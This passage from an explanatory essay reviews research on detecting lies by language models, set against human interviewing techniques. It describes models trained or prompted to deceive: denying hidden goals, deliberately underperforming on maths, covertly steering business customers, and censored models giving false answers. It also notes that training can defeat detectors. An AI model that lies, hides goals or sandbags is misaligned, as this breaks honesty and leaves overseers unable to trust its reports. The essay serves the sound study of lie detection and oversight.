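Pacchiardi and colleagues fitted the formula to lies and truths from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT-era model, and measured its success by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On new questions of the same kind, the AUC was almost 1. It was 0.76 in role-play scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to, such as selling a dog breed with health problems. When the model went along with a user's wrong suggestion, the AUC was 0.42,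 slightly worse than guessing, but it rose to 0.74 when the formula used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers.

The method works because a model that has just lied tends to answer the questions differently from one that hasn't. It doesn't require a theory of cognitive load, since each question takes one word to answer and, because of the resets, the model never has to keep its 48 answers consistent. It also doesn't depend on missing knowledge, because many of the questions have no right answer.

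*I don't find the lie detection results that surprising*, by one of the paper's authors, explains that the most useful pattern was that models that had lied were more likely to call lying morally acceptable. They were also somewhat more likely to say that they had lied. On one dataset, when asked whether their previous statement was accurate, lying models said yes 73% of the time, compared with 95% for honest models. A "no" was therefore about five times as likely from a liar (27% against 5%), while a "yes" was only weak evidence of honesty. The formula gets its accuracy by combining many such differences.

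The detector may also be detecting a readiness to lie rather than a lie. Its score correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with the probability that the model would lie in its next answers. It could therefore wrongly flag a model that had been told to lie but hadn't yet done so, or miss one that had lied and was then told to be truthful. This helps explain why the factual questions worked poorly in the role-play scenarios, since a salesman who lies about a dog's health has no reason to lie when asked about Venezuela.

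### Asking "Did you lie?"

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested the unrelated questions and three other detectors on newer models. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also developed a more direct method. They asked the model whether it had lied in its last message and, as it answered yes or no, applied a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the network. They had trained the probe on examples in which models lied and confessed, lied and denied it, or told the truth, so it could detect a lie even when the model answered "no".

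The first test used trivia questions that the models could answer correctly, with prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on the more capable ones.

For the second test, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One had learned to treat the user as a woman. It used feminine forms when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. Another deliberately did badly on maths questions asked in English. Such a model is lying only if it still knows the truth, and training can also make it believe the false statement or repeat it by reflex. The researchers therefore kept only denials where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth.

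The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on truths.

| Detector | Lies that a prompt encouraged | Lies that training instilled |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |
| Probe on the original answer | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |

The fourth detector, a language model that read the suspect's reasoning, was 82% accurate on the trained models. That figure is inflated because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

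The unrelated questions did little better than chance even when a prompt, rather than training, gave the model its secret about the user's gender, so training doesn't fully explain their poor results. The method apparently detects only a narrow kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe remained 85% accurate on the prompted version, so training probably caused its poor results on the trained one.

Some of the lost accuracy may be recoverable by adjusting the detectors' thresholds. Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds of the three detectors in the table so that each would flag 1% of ordinary answers, which can be far too strict or too lenient for a different kind of conversation. AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.62 for the unrelated questions and 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe on the trained models, so both separated lies from truths better than their accuracy suggests.

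Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, did much better with seven of the same trained models and an eighth of their own. They trained their probes on about 163,000 far more varied transcripts. Each test compared a model's denial of a goal it had with its honest denial of a goal it didn't have. They added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's readings for "Yes" and "No". The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret about gender, and 0.63 for the one that underperformed at maths.

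Detection may not depend mainly on the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues got a median AUC of 0.913 by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the admission and the denial, against 0.908 for one of their best probes. A model that has lied can deny it and still assign a higher probability to the admission than an honest model does. An interviewer who sees only the word "Yes" would miss this, but could detect it from the token probabilities without looking inside the network.

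The probe's results on the eighth model depended on which users the model was talking to. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with users on the free service. The probe had an AUC of 0.997 on denials to business customers and caught 94% of the lies while flagging 2% of honest denials. At the same false-alarm rate, it flagged only 2% of the denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when it is in its free-service role. If so, an interviewer has to question the model in the role in which it deceives people.

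### Questioning censored models

Researchers created those lies for their experiments, but developers have trained some publicly released models to make false statements. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) questioned Chinese models about politically sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often refused or gave false answers, but they occasionally answered correctly, which suggests that they had the correct information.

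The test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts. The researchers took the facts from an uncensored model's answers and checked them with another model. They generated ten separate answers to each question, which they called the interrogation setting. A fact counted as revealed if more answers stated it than contradicted it.

Repeating a question helps because the answers vary. If a model mentions a fact at random in one answer out of five, the chance that at least one of ten answers includes it is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Asking in separate conversations also prevents the model from seeing its earlier answers and sticking to them.

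Repetition alone revealed 26% of the facts from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of the two main models. After the researchers trained it on general examples of honesty, the figure rose to 73%. The examples had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so the model must already have contained the facts. This method requires retraining the model, which an outside interviewer usually can't do.

Some methods needed only a different prompt. In one, the researchers dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document in which a censored AI gave an evasive answer and an "Unbiased AI" was about to give a better one. In another, they put 16 questions with truthful answers before the sensitive question. Both methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Honesty scores fell when the researchers imitated an interviewer who pushes back, by starting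 the user's reply with "No," and having the model complete it.

Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the 16 examples helped because filling the context window impairs the model's ability to hide information. That would resemble cognitive load, and it fits the finding that random chat examples also helped. But more than 16 examples worked less well, and nothing suggests that the model was running out of capacity. It seems at least as likely that a model that has just answered a string of questions helpfully tends to keep doing so. Turning reasoning on or off also made no significant difference to honesty, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these falsehoods take much mental work.

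Casademunt and colleagues also asked the censored models to judge their own answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, the models detected falsehoods almost as well as uncensored GPT-4.1 mini. The models did worse when asked directly whether their last response was inaccurate. The larger model, Qwen3-32B, still gave useful judgments but more often labelled truthful answers inaccurate. The smaller model labelled truthful answers inaccurate more often than false ones.

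A model can be shown its own answer in a new chat as if a stranger had written it, which a detective can't do with a suspect's alibi. This can expose a falsehood even though the same network produced the answer and judges it. Casademunt and colleagues left out answers that were partly true and partly false, so the test was easier than judging every answer would be. Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their probes on the same 90 questions, again keeping only clear cases, and the AUC was at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

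### Police techniques without a lie

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, adapted police interviewing to find out whether a model's training data had included information about a particular person or organisation, which matters for privacy and copyright. The model had no reason to lie, so the interviews tested whether it had learned any such information rather than whether it was being deceptive.

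For the test on people, Zhu and Yang took 1,000 names from Wikipedia pages in the models' training data. They made up another 1,000 by joining half of one name to half of another. Each name came with 20 clues, such as related people and places, and the model had to say who the person was. If the person was in the training data, the model's answers should stay similar even when the interviewer varies the prompt. If not, the answers are guesses and should vary more. A classifier used the similarity between answers to decide whether the person was in the training data.

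The table shows each technique's best balanced accuracy on OpenLLaMA-7B, a small open model.

| Police technique | Version for a model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling events in a different order (the cognitive interview) | Give the clues in different orders | 93.0% |
| Interviewing witnesses separately (PEACE, a police interviewing framework) | Vary how randomly the model picks its words | 91.5% |
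| Changing perspective (the cognitive interview) | Give different selections of the clues | 91.3% |
| Presenting false evidence (the Reid technique, a controversial way of seeking confessions) | Replace one clue with a false one | 88.5% |
| Disclosing evidence gradually (strategic use of evidence) | Add the clues one at a time | 83.0% |

Changing the order worked best, but this isn't evidence for reverse-order recall, because the model didn't have to tell anything backwards. The change only tested whether its answer stayed the same. The advantage disappeared at a strict threshold. When the classifier wrongly flagged only 1% of the made-up people, changing the order identified at most 31% of the real ones, while giving different selections of clues identified up to 73%.

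Gradual disclosure did worst on people and second worst on organisations. This was a weak test of strategic use of evidence, which requires a suspect who has already committed to a story. The models had no story to defend, and each prompt was separate, so a new clue couldn't contradict anything they had said. Zhu and Yang also scored this technique differently, comparing each answer only with the one before it.

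The made-up people are also a problem because each one's clues came from 20 different pages, while a real person's clues all came from one page and belonged together. Responses from Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model, sometimes included a comment that the list looked random. Some of the classifier's accuracy may therefore come from mismatched clues rather than from what the model has memorized. The best result on Qwen2.5-72B was 88.3%, again from changing the order.

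None of these experiments properly tested strategic use of evidence. In a proper test, a lying model would commit to a false story while the interviewer held back a record that contradicted it, and honest models would face the same questions and record. The case for using the technique on machines therefore still rests on the reasoning behind it and on results with people.

### What gave the models away

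These methods succeeded for different reasons, which affects how easily a model could escape them.

| Method | What it mainly exploits | What would help the model escape |
|---|---|---|
| Connected questions about an invented life | Missing knowledge | A fuller profile |
| The same questions in a fresh session | Missing knowledge of earlier answers | A saved transcript |
| Unrelated yes-or-no questions | A habit of answering differently after a lie | Training that removes the habit |
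| "Did you lie?" with a probe or token probabilities | A statistical trace of the lie | Training that weakens the trace |
| Ten separate answers from a censored model | True answers that sometimes slip out | More thorough censorship |
| Clues in a different order | A habit of giving stable answers about familiar people | The same stock reply for everyone |

None of the successes clearly depends on load. The best candidates are OpenCharacter's trouble later in the interview and the 16 examples that loosened censorship, but both have other plausible explanations. None of these experiments set out to test load, so the results don't rule out an effect.

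A model's missing knowledge looks like a more durable weakness than its statistical habits. A better model can write a richer life story, but it still can't reliably describe a real office it has no information about. Statistical habits are attractive when the interviewer has no evidence to check the story against. But they depend on how developers trained the model, and the results with unrelated questions show that a detector can fail badly when that training changes.

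## Whether the questioner must share the liar's limits

An interviewer who shares the liar's limits has an advantage in choosing questions, because she can often tell what the liar will find hard by trying it herself. A detective who gets muddled recounting her own weekend backwards can expect a suspect to get muddled too. The same exercise would mislead her about a language model, which can easily reverse a short story. But human limits also hinder the interviewer, who may miss a contradiction in the current answer while planning the next question.

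### The interviewer's own load

An interviewer has to listen, remember, think of the next question and often watch the suspect's face. Giorgianni, Vrij and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of the Interviewer's Cognitive Load on the Quality of the Forensic Interview*, tested whether hiding the face would help. They recorded six people describing a mock secret-agent mission in which they had bought an item in a shop, met a contact in a café and hidden a package. Three told the truth, and the other three lied about the meeting place, the contact, and the package's contents and hiding place.

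Then 120 students and staff at the University of Portsmouth each played the interviewer for one of the recordings. Half watched the video and half heard only the audio. Nobody could take notes. Afterwards they recalled what they could, listed the questions they would ask and decided whether the speaker was lying.

| | Video with sound | Sound only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct details recalled (average) | 39.4 | 41.3 |
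| Questions proposed (average) | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Truths identified | 6 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Lies identified | 15 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Overall accuracy | 35.0% | 61.7% |

The listeners thought of more questions than the viewers and judged more accurately, although the differences in recall and in lies identified were not statistically significant. Their questions were no better, since about 77% were of the kinds that researchers recommend, such as "What time did you meet the agent?", compared with 80% of the viewers' questions.

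Cognitive load probably doesn't explain these results. Viewers and listeners reported about the same mental effort and remembered about the same amount. The pictures may have misled the viewers, who disbelieved an honest speaker 24 times out of 30. There were only three honest speakers, so one or two who looked shifty could have caused much of this disbelief. Bond and DePaulo's far larger analysis found 54% accuracy both with pictures and without them.

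The participants could also wait until the recording ended before thinking of questions, which a real interviewer can't do. Giorgianni and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Hanway and colleagues that came closer to the real task. Mock interviewers who had to follow a recorded interview carefully while thinking of questions recalled it less accurately than people with no instructions. But those who only had to follow it carefully also recalled it less accurately, so thinking of questions may not have been the cause.

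If an interviewer's load matters, two people can share it. Giorgianni and colleagues suggest having a second interviewer listen from another room, without seeing the suspect, and pass on follow-up questions.

### What observers make of a pause

An interviewer who knows from experience what makes people hesitate might be good at interpreting a suspect's pauses. In each of the two experiments by Brennan and Hutchison described earlier, three research assistants watched the recordings and judged each answer true or false. Three assistants saw 75 speakers in the first experiment, and a different three saw 155 in the second, with 32 questions per speaker. Nobody told the assistants that the researchers were interested in timing.

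The assistants were better at telling a speaker's lies from their truths if the speaker was slow to begin lying, and worse if the speaker was slow to begin telling the truth. In the first experiment this pattern was reliable only under high load, but in the second it appeared under both high and low load. Even where the pattern appeared, response times explained only about 5% to 9% of the variation in how accurately the assistants judged different speakers.

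These are correlations, and a slow speaker may look uneasy in other ways too. Brennan and Hutchison describe a more direct test from 1978, in which Kraut edited a silence of one or seven seconds into a recording just before the speaker admitted or denied using marijuana. After the longer pause, listeners were more likely to judge the denial a lie but also more likely to believe the admission. They seem to have considered why the speaker would need the time, perhaps to invent a denial or to work up the courage to confess.

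The same kind of sympathy can protect honest people. One of Brennan and Hutchison's questions was "What is the last name of your father's mother?", which many people would need a moment to remember. An interviewer who would also need a moment can allow for the pause. That intuition is useless with a machine, because a four-minute silence may reflect only an effort setting.

### A person questioning a machine

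A typed interview with a model is much easier to keep track of, because the interviewer can search the transcript, spend an hour on the next question, and has no face to watch. It is harder to predict which questions the model will find difficult. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a question from Japanese quizzes that 67% of people correctly answered with "lantern", while OpenAI's GPT-4o often answered "torch".

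*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on trivia questions at beginner, intermediate and expert level. The French speakers' accuracy fell gradually as the questions got harder. On topics where the models lacked knowledge, their accuracy stayed close to chance at every level, even beginner. An interviewer who assumes that any honest speaker could answer a beginner's question might therefore mistake a model's lack of knowledge for evasion.

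Human judgement still has some value here. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments more accurately on questions that human experts had rated as easier. Experts' ratings may carry over to models better than a layperson's sense of what is obvious. But all three comparisons measured errors on questions that models were trying to answer correctly, and none measured which lies are hard for a model to keep up.

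The game *RogueAI*, mentioned earlier, did involve lying. Players knew that one of the two agents was allowed to deceive them, and they could ask each agent up to four questions. The deceptive agent could also tell the truth whenever that suited its purpose. In one scenario, the honest agent had an embarrassing malfunction that it would disclose only under pressure, like an innocent suspect with something else to hide.

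Over three days, members of the public completed 415 games in Italian. Players picked out the deceptive agent 56.6% of the time, a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A simple rule based on the deceptive agent's tendency to give shorter, more hedged and less helpful replies was right 75.6% of the time.

Players could notice which agent was being less helpful without knowing anything about a model's memory. They apparently did badly because they overlooked that clue, much as people watching human suspects rely on the wrong cues. But both the players and the rule had an advantage that most interviewers lack, because there were two suspects to compare and exactly one was known to be the deceiver.

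### A machine questioning a machine

A model that interviews another model can refer to the whole transcript while preparing the next question. It could check each new answer against all earlier answers, although the interference results suggest that it might confuse versions of a detail that had changed many times.

Models are not very good at predicting their own failures, so they may not have a good sense of what other models find hard either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment in which models rated the difficulty of graduate economics exam problems on a scale of 1 to 10. The ratings poorly predicted whether the model would succeed. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on problems whose original version the model had rated easy.

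A questioner can measure difficulty instead of guessing it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes a question's difficulty for people from a model's expected success rate, which is the probability that the model answers correctly when its answers vary between attempts. It also uses probes to look for both kinds of difficulty inside the network before the model answers.

A questioner needs to know the suspect's limits, and sharing them is only one way to learn them. If the suspect is a model, an interviewer could try a candidate question on 100 copies that have a true story to tell and 100 that have a false one. If 95 of the honest copies and 60 of the lying copies answer without a mistake, the question is worth using. If only 60 of each do, the question is equally hard for both groups and doesn't help tell them apart. This would test the load interaction on the model under suspicion,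 and a human could run it as well as another model could.

| Questioner and suspect | What the questioner can track | What difficulty the questioner can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Person and person | A few points at a time, more with notes or a colleague | A good deal, from experience |
| Person and machine | A saved transcript, read slowly | Some, with surprising mistakes, unless tests on copies are possible |
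| Machine and machine | The whole transcript, with some risk of confusing similar details | Little from self-assessment, more from tests on copies |

### Rewinding and copying a suspect

If a detective reveals evidence too early, such as a door log, she can't make the suspect forget it. An interviewer questioning a model can restore the conversation to the point before the disclosure and try again, perhaps asking about the office keys first. The model won't have access to the earlier attempt, but the interviewer can keep a record of both.

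Copies also allow an experiment that nobody can run on a single person. Suppose an AI agent may have deleted a company's files. An interviewer could tell 50 copies of the agent that the server log survived and another 50 that it was lost. If 40 copies in the first group admit the deletion but only 10 in the second, the agent's answer depends on what it expects the interviewer can prove. Strategic use of evidence exploits the same weakness in people. Some models agree with whatever a user asserts, so the interviewer would also need to run the experiment on an agent known to have deleted nothing.

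Questioning ten copies of a model is more like asking one suspect the same question ten times, with the suspect forgetting each answer, than like the old police practice of questioning suspects separately. Two suspects who had lunch together each have their own memory of it.

Agreement between copies is therefore weaker evidence of truth than agreement between people, because copies may share a guess, as in the earlier ticket desk example. If a model says "left" 90% of the time, two copies will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), whereas two human liars who each pick a side at random will agree only 50% of the time. Asking more copies helps, because ten copies would all agree only about 35% of the time. But if the model always says "left", no number of copies will expose the guess.

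For the same reason, copies may all arrive at the same cover story without communicating. A detective can also offer one accomplice a lighter sentence for exposing the other, which works because the two have different interests. Copies of a model have no obvious reason to expose each other.

Disagreement between answers is more informative, but it doesn't prove deception, because Kim and colleagues' agents changed some answers in fresh sessions even when told to be sincere. Deceptive answers were less stable than honest ones in Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas, so repeated questioning may still help if the interviewer knows how much an honest model's answers vary.

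### Testing for recognition

An interviewer can also look for knowledge the suspect denies having. In the Concealed Information Test, the interviewer presents a true detail of the crime among plausible decoys. A suspect in the laptop theft might hear that the thief carried the computer out in a rucksack, a suitcase, a shopping bag or a pillowcase. An innocent person should react similarly to all four, but someone who remembers the pillowcase may react more strongly to it, even while denying everything.

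Researchers have measured that reaction in the skin, in brain activity and, as Brennan and Hutchison note, in slower answers. An innocent person has a one-in-four chance of reacting most to the true detail. Over five such questions, the chance of doing so every time is 1 in 1,024. The test fails if the newspapers have printed the details or the thief never noticed them. It catches people who know something they shouldn't, while strategic use of evidence depends on the liar not knowing what the police know.

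Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted the test to models that deliberately give wrong answers. Each option in a multiple-choice question produces its own activations, a long list of numbers inside the network. Dingeto took questions that a model answered correctly when it had no reason to hide anything. For each, he subtracted the average activations of the wrong options from those of the right one, then averaged the results to get a list of numbers called w. An option in a new question gets the score:

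score = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

x is the list of activations for that option. If each list had only two numbers and w were (2, 1), an option with activations (3, 1) would score 7 and one with (1, 0) would score 2. The method takes the highest-scoring option as the answer that the model recognises. Police must know the true detail to use the human test, but this version can reveal an answer that the questioner doesn't know.

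Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The method identified the correct answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four options. On questions whose answers the models didn't know, it scored between 0.28 and 0.40. It scored 0.93 on a model that gave correct answers only after receiving a password.

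The results were very different when training had removed the knowledge. After a procedure called unlearning, one model's score fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 it got on questions whose answers it had never known. The test can therefore help distinguish a model that won't answer from one that can't, which an interviewer cannot do from a wrong answer alone.

Dingeto also gives evidence that the network uses w when it chooses an answer. Adding w to the activations of a wrong option made one model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random changes of the same kind.

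Looking inside the network didn't always separate hidden answers from unknown ones better than looking at the outputs. For the password-protected model, the AUC was 0.89 with the internal method and 0.85 with the outputs. For another altered model, the outputs did slightly better (0.86 against 0.85). Combining the two methods worked best for both models. To flag hidden answers this way, the questioner also needs a copy of the model from before anyone altered it.

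Training a model against such a readout can defeat it. Dingeto built a model that kept its abilities while its score on the readout fell to the level for unknown questions.

The human test is used to find out whether someone was at a crime scene, whereas Dingeto mostly used exam questions about general and scientific knowledge. Those results don't show whether the method would reveal which file an agent had deleted.

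### When the model plays a part

Reading a model's internal states is harder when the model is playing a character with false beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models. The models gave half of the answers as an ordinary assistant and half as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The researchers then tested whether eight existing probes ranked the true answers above the false ones.

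Most of the probes did well at first on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and every true one followed an instruction to be helpful, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. To prevent this, the researchers placed the true answers after the character's instructions as well, so that the flat-earther, for example, appeared to have said that the Earth is round.

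| Probe on Llama 3.3 70B | Different instructions | Same instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast between honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Answer to "did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Paired true and false replies in the same context | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 |

On Google's Gemma 4, the AUC of the "did you lie?" probe fell from 1.00 to 0.17. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the truth as the lie. A model playing a flat-earther tells the truth but breaks character when it says the Earth is round, and several probes apparently responded to the break in character. The new probe did better because its training examples included true answers that disobeyed an instruction. Part of the drop in the other probes may have come from the artificial test, since the models hadn't chosen to give those true answers in that role.

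Researchers could also disagree about what a probe should detect here. Von Klinski and colleagues count the flat-earther's answers as lies because the same model contradicts them when it acts as an ordinary assistant. But an actor who recites false lines isn't lying to the audience, and a probe that tracks the character's beliefs may correctly detect whether the character believes the answer. Still, someone who asks the model for medical advice needs to know when the answer is false, whatever role the model is playing.

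A probe can also detect the wording of a lie instead of the lie itself. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that falsely denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Some of their detectors used the difference between a model's activations when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones, but these mostly responded to the words of a denial. When every reply, honest or dishonest, was "I do not know the answer", the three main versions did no better than random directions in the network on two of the four models.

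The researchers then tried detecting knowledge instead of deception, as the Concealed Information Test does. They took 60 questions that a model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and followed each with the same denial. The detector separated lies from identical honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. When Al Zami and colleagues set cutoffs to flag only 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught even half of the lies on any model.
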